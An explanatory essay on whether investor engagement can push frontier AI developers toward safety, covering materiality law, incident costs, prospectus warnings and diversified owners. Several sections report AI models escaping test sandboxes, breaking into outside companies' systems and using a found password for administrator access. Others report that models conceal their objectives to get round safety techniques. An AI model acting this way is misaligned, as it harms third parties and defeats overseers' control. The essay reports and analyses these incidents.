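# Investor engagement as a way to make companies take AI safety seriously

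## What is investor engagement, and what does AI safety mean to an investor?

Investor engagement means using an investor's position to influence how managers run a company, through talks, votes, proposals or other pressure. Investors have long used it on matters such as executive pay and climate change. Some people now hope to use it for AI safety, the work of making sure AI systems behave as intended and do not cause severe harm, including through loss of human control. They argue that a company that neglects safety puts the value of its shares at risk, which gives shareholders a financial reason to object. This argument matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

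### Shares, owners and managers

A share is a small piece of ownership in a company. Its holder can sell it and is entitled to part of any profits the company pays out. An ordinary share also carries a vote, though at many technology companies some classes of share carry more votes than others. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, and in the United States they also vote on the pay of top executives. Few shareholders attend the annual meeting. Most authorise someone else, called a proxy, to vote for them. Before the meeting, the company sends them a proxy statement explaining the questions on the ballot.

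Intermediaries hold much of this voting power on behalf of the people whose savings paid for the shares. Pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds are known as asset owners. When a teacher pays into a pension fund, the fund often hires an asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, which invests the money and commonly casts the votes as well. The manager has the staff and meets the executives, but the owner can instruct the manager or take the money elsewhere. An asset owner that worries about a risk may therefore have to persuade its manager before it can persuade any company.

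Both have a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to manage other people's money with care and in their interest. A pension trustee may breach that duty by ignoring a serious risk, or by giving up returns for a cause the pensioners never chose. *Shareholder activism* (2022), a forum post by sbehmer, interprets US law as letting private foundations accept lower returns but requiring public pension funds to maximise theirs, though the funds have a good deal of latitude in practice. If this interpretation, by a writer who claimed no expertise in corporate governance, is roughly right, it explains why advocates put so much weight on a business case, since large funds need a financial reason to act.

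Engagement usually starts in private. *Shareholder activism* describes a sequence in which one shareholder first asks management for a change. If management refuses, the shareholder can put a resolution or rival board candidates on the ballot. The two sides then campaign, and all the shareholders vote. A full contest costs the challenger around $2 million and the company around $4 million, so both have a reason to settle early.

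Investors can also sell their shares or decline to buy them. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research on how investors change companies' environmental and social effects. It separates engagement from capital allocation (moving money towards some firms and away from others) and from indirect effects. For shares that trade on a stock exchange, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, regards engagement and stewardship (the continuing oversight of companies one has invested in) as the primary mechanisms for creating change. Someone who buys such a share normally buys it from another investor, so the company receives nothing. An investor who sells because of safety concerns also passes the vote to a buyer who may not share them.

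### When a risk counts as material

Lawyers and investors ask whether a risk is material, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision to buy, sell or vote. The US definition comes from a takeover dispute. National Industries bought 34% of the votes in a company, TSC, and then proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the proxy statement for the deal left out important facts. The appeal court held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

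In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

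The U.S. Supreme Court set a further rule for uncertain events, such as a possible safety failure, in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied that it was discussing a merger. When the merger went ahead, investors who had sold in the meantime sued, claiming that the denials had held the share price down. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a balance between its probability and its expected magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. NYU Law's summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, describes this as multiplying the chance of the event, *p*, by the loss it would bring, *L*. A 50% chance of losing 1% of a company's value and a 1% chance of losing half of it both give an expected loss of 0.5%.

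An unlikely accident can thus be material if it is large enough, and the case for AI safety relies on this. But the Court set no threshold for the product of probability and magnitude, and estimates of *p* for a severe AI accident vary enormously. Investors need not wait for statistical proof, though. In a 2011 case, a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from its drug should count only if they revealed a statistically significant rise in risk. The Court rejected this rule, as the law firm Proskauer reported in *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*. By the same reasoning, a handful of AI incidents could be material.

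These cases concern what companies tell their shareholders. They do not require a company to reduce the risk, and harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it matters to a reasonable investor.

### Responsible AI and AI safety

Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant and a trustee of a police pension fund, argued in an August 2026 column for Institutional Investor that the investment industry has concentrated on the wrong category of AI risk. Most of its work is on "responsible AI", which covers bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and job losses. These issues concern systems already in use, such as hiring software that unfairly marks down women. Calvello lists the Principles for Responsible Investment (an investor network with UN backing), the CFA Institute and the large investors Nuveen and Railpen among those who treat these issues as governance risks.

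AI safety concerns whether a system does what its developers want, particularly under stress or as it becomes more capable, and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Calvello's main example is from an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI in mid-July 2026. Two models looking for the answers to the test escaped from a restricted environment, reached the open internet through an unpatched flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

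The difference matters because an investor can press a company hard on AI without raising the second kind of question. A fund may win a report on bias in hiring software and learn nothing about whether the company can contain its most capable models. Academic work on the subject has also leaned towards the first kind of question. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism*, a project to collect data on shareholder campaigns in US and European technology firms, has "responsible tech" in its full title.

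Calvello ties AI safety to fiduciary duty, arguing that a trustee's duty of care covers the risks a prudent investor should have known to ask about as well as those a company discloses. If AI safety is a foreseeable and material risk, a trustee who never asks about it may be in breach. The July incident makes foreseeability easy to accept, but materiality is harder to establish. Calvello calls the risk demonstrably material, but doesn't estimate what the break-in cost OpenAI or its investors or discuss whether it did lasting harm, and says that nobody has yet priced or modelled the risk. The *Basic* test would call for at least rough estimates of *p* and *L*. The column is much stronger as a case for asking questions, since a trustee can reasonably ask about a risk before knowing its size.

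### Where the idea came from

An early statement of the idea came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. In December 2018, Hauke Hillebrandt posted on the movement's online forum, the EA Forum, a summary of a paper in which he and John Halstead argued that donating money usually does more good than impact investing (investing with a social aim). Gabe Rissman posted a reply written with Max Mintz, *Effective Impact Investing*, which is dated 27 February 2019 in the forum's *Socially responsible investing* index. Mintz and Rissman objected that the paper had ignored shareholder advocacy, which they considered the main way to have an effect through listed shares. Their examples were climate policy, antibiotics in farming and guns in grocery stores. They mentioned AI safety only at the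 end, where they asked readers whether investors could encourage technology companies to do more on it.

In the comments, one reader accepted that a company would listen to someone who owned 20% of it, but asked whether there was much difference between owning one share and owning 100. Rissman answered that there was not. Influence grows with the number of shares, Rissman wrote, but it depends more on credibility, and small investors who know a subject well have influenced companies by raising new issues, building coalitions and attracting press coverage. Rissman added that making the business case for AI safety "from an investor perspective" could be an important angle. Elsewhere in the thread, Rissman cited the researcher James Gifford for the view that successful shareholder advocacy works mainly by persuasion rather than coercion.

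Mintz and Rissman both worked in impact investing and acknowledged that this might bias them. Among their critics, Halstead conceded that the paper should have discussed shareholder advocacy in more depth, but still expected the contribution of any single investor to be small. Hillebrandt doubted that holding a few shares adds anything to ordinary campaigning, because a company that wants to maximise its value should listen to a good argument from anybody and ignore a bad one from a small shareholder. Some of the victories also seemed to require little of the company. The grocery chain Kroger sold about $7 million of firearms a year, out of revenues of $123 billion. Rissman replied that shareholders can meet decision-makers more easily than outside campaigners can, and are more credible when they describe a problem as a business risk. Rissman thought shareholders may do better where the risk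 is long-term and not obvious to the public, or where the company does not sell to consumers. AI safety seems to fit the first description fairly well.

Later experience supports the point about credibility, with a qualification. Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, won a contest over board seats at the oil company Exxon while holding only 0.02% of the stock. But the campaign cost about $30 million, according to *Shareholder activism*, and the fund won because much larger shareholders voted for its candidates. The same post lists higher AI safety standards among the changes shareholders might seek, but the biggest concern it raises is that a cause hardly any other shareholders care about will not attract votes.

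A more recent version combines engagement with investment in new companies. ImpactAlpha reported in *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* that Mike Kubzansky, who led the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network, plans an investor network and a fund to engage both AI builders and policymakers. The fund would back AI assurance and safety technology, such as tools for auditing algorithms and detecting deepfakes, so it covers responsible AI as well as safety.

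### The claim in five steps

For investor engagement to make AI safer, five things have to be true:

1. Safety failures cost the company money.
2. Investors see this.
3. Investors can press the company.
4. The company changes what it does.
5. The change lowers the risk.

If any one of the five steps fails, engagement won't achieve its purpose. As a hypothetical example, if each step independently had a 70% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time.

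The second step is harder than it looks. Calvello points out that outside investors have nothing like an audited account of how a model behaves under stress. Even the victims of an incident may not notice it. When Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during testing, two of the three had not known until Anthropic told them.

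The fourth step can also happen without the fifth. As evidence of investors' influence, Mintz and Rissman cited the share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, that published sustainability reports, which rose from 20% in 2011 to 85%. That is a real change in what companies do, but Halstead counted it among the modest effects, and a report does not by itself cut pollution. An AI developer could likewise publish a safety policy and change little else. Or it could become more careful and lose ground to a less careful rival, a problem Hillebrandt raised about corporate campaigns in general. Rissman answered that shareholder campaigns often target a whole industry at once.

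How much pressure investors can put on a company depends partly on whether its shares trade publicly. Publicly traded AI developers include Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. OpenAI is still private. Shareholders in a publicly traded company can vote and have some established ways to reach management, protections that Calvello calls "thin but real". By contrast, those who invest in a private developer through a fund generally learn only what the fund's manager chooses to share.

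## How could poor AI safety cost a company money?

Investors can make a business case for safety only if a failure costs the company money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats AI models that go rogue as an operational risk, which grows as companies give the models more autonomy and more access to real systems. Rolfes expects this risk to hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or damaged trust among business customers. Staff may also leave, and insurers may refuse to pay. These effects are all plausible, but recorded costs range from almost nothing to billions of dollars, and two of the most alarming incidents so far seem to have cost the companies fairly little.

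### What the July 2026 incidents cost

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also breached four other services, and OpenAI then had to work out what they had done. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours (one hour's work by one AI chip each) on this investigation by early August. Its staff were running AI models over more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts valued the computing at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini considered $7 million a safe estimate.

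For comparison, Anthropic took in about that much every hour in the third quarter of 2026, if *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is right that its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, since it could have taken the computing from its existing research budget.

The changes OpenAI made afterwards probably cost much more. It paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) were still on hold on 18 August, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). New safeguards, such as closer monitoring of models during training, add about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of the training. OpenAI spoke of "great cost" but gave no total. On $1 billion of training, 20% would come to $200 million, nearly thirty times the likely cost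 of the investigation.

The incident did not cause all of these costs. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. An unreleased model called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety policy, which committed the company to pause at that point.

OpenAI could also have had to compensate Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI's customers also had little reason to seek compensation. OpenAI's *The Hugging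 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked.

Anthropic found the break-ins by its Claude models when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations, but does not give the cost. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training. Anthropic did not mention this in its July statement.

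An investor would be oversimplifying to conclude that the incidents were cheap and the precautions expensive. A company that had monitored its test systems properly from the start would still have paid for the monitoring, but it might have avoided the two-week stop. OpenAI was also lucky that the victim was Hugging Face. Forlini reported that security experts expect more such incidents. A hospital or a bank might be less forgiving.

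### Lawsuits

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for damages. The developer then has to pay its lawyers and perhaps a settlement, and a court may order it to change its practices. A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including disabling cyber safeguards for its agents and then giving them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI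 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. An order like that could cost a frontier developer far more than damages would, because its rivals would keep developing theirs.

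People have also sued over deaths. Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* notes that the parents of a 16-year-old who took his own life after discussing it with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. It also mentions that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books, though that case had nothing to do with safety.

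US copyright law sets minimum damages for each infringed work, so authors do not have to prove their losses. Victims of a safety failure usually have to prove both their loss and its cause, which makes a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion harder to reach. Even that amount was bearable for Anthropic, since it was just over 1% of the $131 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, the company had on hand in October 2026.

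### Fines and forced withdrawal

Regulators can fine a company or stop it from selling a product. Both happened to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, and the car then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

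California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In September 2024 the US road safety regulator fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. That November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. In December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

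General Motors gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons, so the accident does not explain the whole loss. Still, losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the two fines, which totaled $2 million and were for what it told the authorities rather than for the dragging itself. Newer AI laws allow much larger fines, but a frontier developer would probably still lose more from an order to withdraw its best model than from a fine.

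The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI chose to pause in August under its own policy. A driverless car company needs a permit to put its cars on the road, and a regulator can take that permit away within weeks.

### Customers and staff

Businesses often give the AI models they use access to code, documents or customer records. If a developer seems unable to control its models, these businesses may switch to another supplier. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) points out that Anthropic is exposed to this because it gets much of its revenue from a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft.

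There is little sign that customers left over the July incidents, though. OpenAI's was more serious, since its models found and exploited unknown flaws to get out, while Anthropic's went through a connection someone had left open by mistake. Yet Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the following months, although its revenue still grew by 45% over the quarter. He attributes this to unpopular models, a strong model from OpenAI, complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and possibly a seasonal dip. Customers seem to have cared more about the product than about the break-ins, but one quarter is a poor test, since large customers cannot always switch quickly.

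Caution can also lose customers. Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department, which had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million the year before, also labelled the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the courts have so far split over that label, and that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could badly harm its reputation however the litigation ends. Other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The example is uncomfortable for investors because Anthropic lost business by limiting how others could use its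 models.

The cost of losing staff is harder to estimate. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom joined because they worry about AI, and a researcher who resigns in protest takes knowledge with them and may attract publicity. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 with a warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". According to Institutional Investor, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers had signed a petition that summer asking the United States to pace the development of automated AI deliberately. Nobody has publicly estimated what Coxon's departure cost, and Anthropic still filed to sell shares to the public about seven weeks later.

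### Insurance that leaves AI out

Companies normally insure against rare, large losses. An insurer takes on the risk for a yearly premium, and may charge less to a company that takes good precautions. If the policy excludes AI, the company's shareholders bear any AI losses, and the insurer has no financial reason to inspect the company's AI precautions.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would not cover a settlement as large as Anthropic's with the authors. Stocktwits reported that OpenAI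 and Anthropic were planning to use investors' money to settle large lawsuits.

Anthropic has told investors that losses from an AI catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money. Such gaps in coverage strengthen the financial case for safety somewhat, because they leave shareholders with more of the cost of an accident.

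### What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

To sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), a company must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospectus must include a section on risk factors, which describes what could go wrong for buyers. Anthropic filed a preliminary version on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where the number of shares and the price are still blank, the company says its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

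Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, by Ortutay's count. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of risk factors, out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the same part of Meta's prospectus.

Many of the warnings are ordinary ones about computing costs, competitors and regulation, but others concern harm from AI itself. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some of its own employees worry about this. It warns that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. Claude models now write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could weaken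 the work meant to keep it under control. Nolan adds that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company concedes that it may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions.

Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation against the whole industry, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. A careless company can therefore cost a careful rival's shareholders money. This gives an investor who owns shares in several AI developers a reason to press all of them on safety.

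Anthropic also uses safety as a selling point in its prospectus. According to Ortutay, the company presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI and courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety. If those customers pay for safety, a failure would cost Anthropic more than it would cost a rival with no such reputation.

Anthropic is fairly open in its prospectus about the conflict between safety and growth. According to EconoTimes, it says it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and warns that this could damage its competitive position. Its success depends on having the most capable models, and it admits that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much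 like a normal company as possible. In his view, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and much of the rest is repetitive boilerplate.

### Why a warning is weak evidence

The 93 pages of risks are there mostly because of US securities law, and don't necessarily mean that Anthropic expects any of these losses. Someone who buys shares in an IPO can sue the company if its prospectus contains a material misstatement or omits a material fact that it should have included, without having to show that anybody meant to deceive. A clear warning leaves much less basis for such a suit, because a buyer can hardly claim to have been misled about a danger that the prospectus describes.

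Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, US judges do not consider a forecast misleading if specific warnings accompany it. Congress gave companies similar protection by statute in 1995 but excluded IPOs, so a company going public relies on the judges' doctrine and has a strong reason to make its warnings thorough.

A company can warn of a remote risk in one paragraph, and leaving the warning out could cost it a great deal. A company that expects a catastrophe and one that thinks a catastrophe absurdly unlikely will therefore both print the warning, so an investor who reads it learns very little about the probability. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *TSC*, that managers would bury shareholders in trivial information.

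Anthropic had a further reason to mention extinction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan writes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making models do what their developers intend), put it above 10% within the decade. After that, leaving extinction out of the filing would have helped any future plaintiff. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

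The State of AI, a news site, took a different view before the filing. It argued that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk without much consequence, and even benefit from it, because the talk set the company apart from its rivals. A prospectus is different because officers and directors sign it and can be liable for what it contains. This argument is fair for optimistic statements but weaker for warnings, since signers have much more to fear from saying too little about a risk than from saying too much.

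Statements about things that have already happened are more useful. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing security failures as mere possibilities when, they alleged, its managers already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data on the Google+ social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. (The settlement is also a reminder that hiding a failure can cost more than the failure.)

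A company that has had an incident therefore needs to disclose it. Anthropic states as fact that people have bypassed its safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though its July statement had named only three. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors can learn something from these passages about how often controls fail, but not what the failures will cost.

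### How share prices react

If investors believe that a failure will cost a company money, its share price should fall when the news comes out. Economists measure this with event studies. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, using its past prices. They then subtract the expected movement from the actual one on the days around the event. What remains is the abnormal return:

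abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *α* and *β* describe the share's usual relation to the market. A single result is weak evidence because other news may have moved the price that day, so an average over many events is more reliable.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July 2026, so nobody could measure how a safety failure affected their share prices. Data breaches at public companies are a reasonable substitute. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) studied 66 internet security breaches between 1996 and 2001. The companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or about $1.65 billion each, within two days of the announcement.

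In later work on successful cyberattacks, Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that shareholders lost far more than the attacks cost in direct expenses, but that the losses were concentrated in attacks that took customers' financial data. The $7 million that OpenAI may have spent on its investigation could therefore understate the damage to the company. However, its customers lost no data, and investors in the cyberattack research tended to react little to such incidents. The comparison is loose, because outsiders attacked the companies in that research, whereas OpenAI's own models did the attacking.

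News of AI errors has moved share prices. On 8 February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value, nearly 8%, after journalists noticed a harmless factual mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. Microsoft had presented an AI version of its search engine the day before, and investors seem to have read the error as evidence that Google was falling behind. A fall like that gives managers a reason to build a better product quickly, but not necessarily a safer one.

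Ordinary business news can also affect a company's value more than the average breach does. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value, according to Mowshowitz, even though revenue had grown by 45% that quarter.

### Setting the expected loss against the price of prevention

As a made-up example, suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and each year faces a 1% chance of an incident that destroys 10% of its value. The incident would cost shareholders $150 billion, so the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, equal to paying Anthropic's settlement with the authors every year.

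Both inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows the expected yearly loss for the same company under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of an incident | Incident destroys 1% of value | Incident destroys 10% of value | Incident destroys 50% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| 1% | $150 million | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
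| 5% | $750 million | $7.5 billion | $37.5 billion |

The largest figure is 2,500 times the smallest, so a sceptical executive and a worried investor could both use this method honestly and reach very different figures.

Even the middle figure may not worry investors much. If the risk never changed and investors discounted future losses at 10% a year, the expected losses would reduce the company's value today by about $15 billion, or 1%. Disappointing quarterly results can easily reduce it by more.

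Managers also have to consider how much a precaution would reduce the risk. Suppose some measures would halve the yearly chance of the incident from 1% to 0.5%, saving shareholders $750 million a year on average. If the measures added 20% to a $5 billion training bill, they would cost $1 billion, and a board that thought only about shareholders would reject them. If the chance had started at 2%, the same measures would save $1.5 billion, and the board should pay for them. The measures break even at a starting chance of about 1.3% a year, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can yet estimate the risk that precisely.

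## Which AI risks does the financial case leave out?

A board that judges a precaution only by what it saves shareholders ignores harm to everyone else. Economists call such harm an external cost because it falls on people other than those who caused it. Hugging Face, for instance, had to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's models.

A worse incident could cost outsiders much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called the economic damage from the Hugging Face break-in minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, more capable but with no better aims, could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the victims would own no shares in the developer responsible.

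Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's prospectus counts the losses AI could cause the company's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to others. Working with Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples include a person whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. These are responsible AI problems, but counting only shareholders' losses also leaves out the harm that a loss of control over AI could do to others.

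Lawsuits and fines make companies pay for some of the harm they cause others, but they work less well when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people. Some harms might even raise profits. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society. Investors in a developer that ended up with much of that wealth would profit.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The board may therefore accept a precaution that costs shareholders more than it saves them. Anthropic tells investors that its directors' duties may conflict with financial performance and affect the value of its Class A shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training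 by More Than a Month* (2026). But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the board balances the competing interests, so the people harmed cannot enforce the duty.

### Why shareholders can prefer the more dangerous option

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a company owes more than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and its victims normally cannot pursue the shareholders for the rest. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, an accident that does $15 trillion of damage costs shareholders no more than one that does $1.5 trillion.

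This can make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose the company would certainly be worth $1.5 trillion if it developed a model cautiously. If it hurried, it would have a 90% chance of being worth $2 trillion and a 10% chance of a disaster that destroyed the company and cost other people $5 trillion.

- For shareholders, hurrying is worth 0.9 × $2 trillion = $1.8 trillion.
- For society as a whole, it is worth 0.9 × $2 trillion − 0.1 × $5 trillion = $1.3 trillion.

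Shareholders who cared only about money would choose to hurry, although caution would be better for society. If they had to pay for the damage themselves, they would choose caution too. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Managers may be more careful because they could lose their jobs and reputations, but the shareholders' financial interest does not encourage that care.

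Many shareholders also expect to sell before an accident happens. A precaution costs money now, while the accident it prevents may be years away. Someone who sells before then loses nothing unless buyers already see the danger and pay less for the shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive facing a delayed launch after the company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a revenue shortfall for the quarter.

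Reuters calculated in 2020 that investors held US shares for an average of about five and a half months. Frequent traders pull that average down, but an index fund, which buys every share in a market index, may hold for decades. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, even an investor who plans to hold shares for a fairly short time has reason to worry.

Human extinction is the risk that the financial case captures worst. A shareholder would lose their whole stake, just as they would in an ordinary bankruptcy. The probability-times-magnitude method from *Basic* therefore gives a 1% chance that everyone dies the same weight as a 1% chance that a rival makes the company worthless.

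Extinction would destroy every company, not just AI developers. If an investor who discounts future profits at 10% a year comes to expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction, they should discount those profits at about 11% instead. Shares in a company with steady profits would then be worth about 9% less, whether the company develops AI or runs a chain of bakeries. Because the AI developer's share price would fall no further than the bakery chain's, its managers would have no particular reason to respond.

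Humanity as a whole has more to lose than investors do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the trade-off between existential risk and faster growth in consumption, and concludes that society is significantly underinvesting in AI safety even on fairly conservative assumptions. The results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk, so they support the claim that spending is too low better than they support any particular level of spending.

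### Investors who own a slice of everything

This account treats shareholders as if they owned only one company. Large pension funds and index funds are diversified owners, which means they hold shares across nearly the whole economy. If an AI developer damages other businesses, such a fund loses money on its shares in those businesses.

Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer $10 billion and cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the developer $200 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. The table compares the developer with two of its owners.

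| Who decides | Cost of the measure | Expected saving | Better off financially? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $10 billion | 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion | No |
| A fund that owns 1% of everything | $0.1 billion | 1% × 1% × $5.2 trillion = $0.52 billion | Yes |
| A founder who owns 10% of the developer and little else | $1 billion | 10% × $2 billion = $0.2 billion | No |

The developer would refuse the measure, while the fund would gain more than five times what it paid. The fund's size doesn't change the answer, because an investor who owned only a millionth of everything would see the cost and the saving shrink in proportion.

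James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed this idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), which described large pension funds as "universal owners". Most later work concerned the environment. A 2011 report for two UN-backed investor bodies estimated that human activity caused $6.6 trillion of environmental damage in 2008, about 11% of world output, and attributed roughly a third of it to the 3,000 largest listed companies. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon argued that a diversified investor could gain by making oil companies cut their emissions, even if those companies became less profitable.

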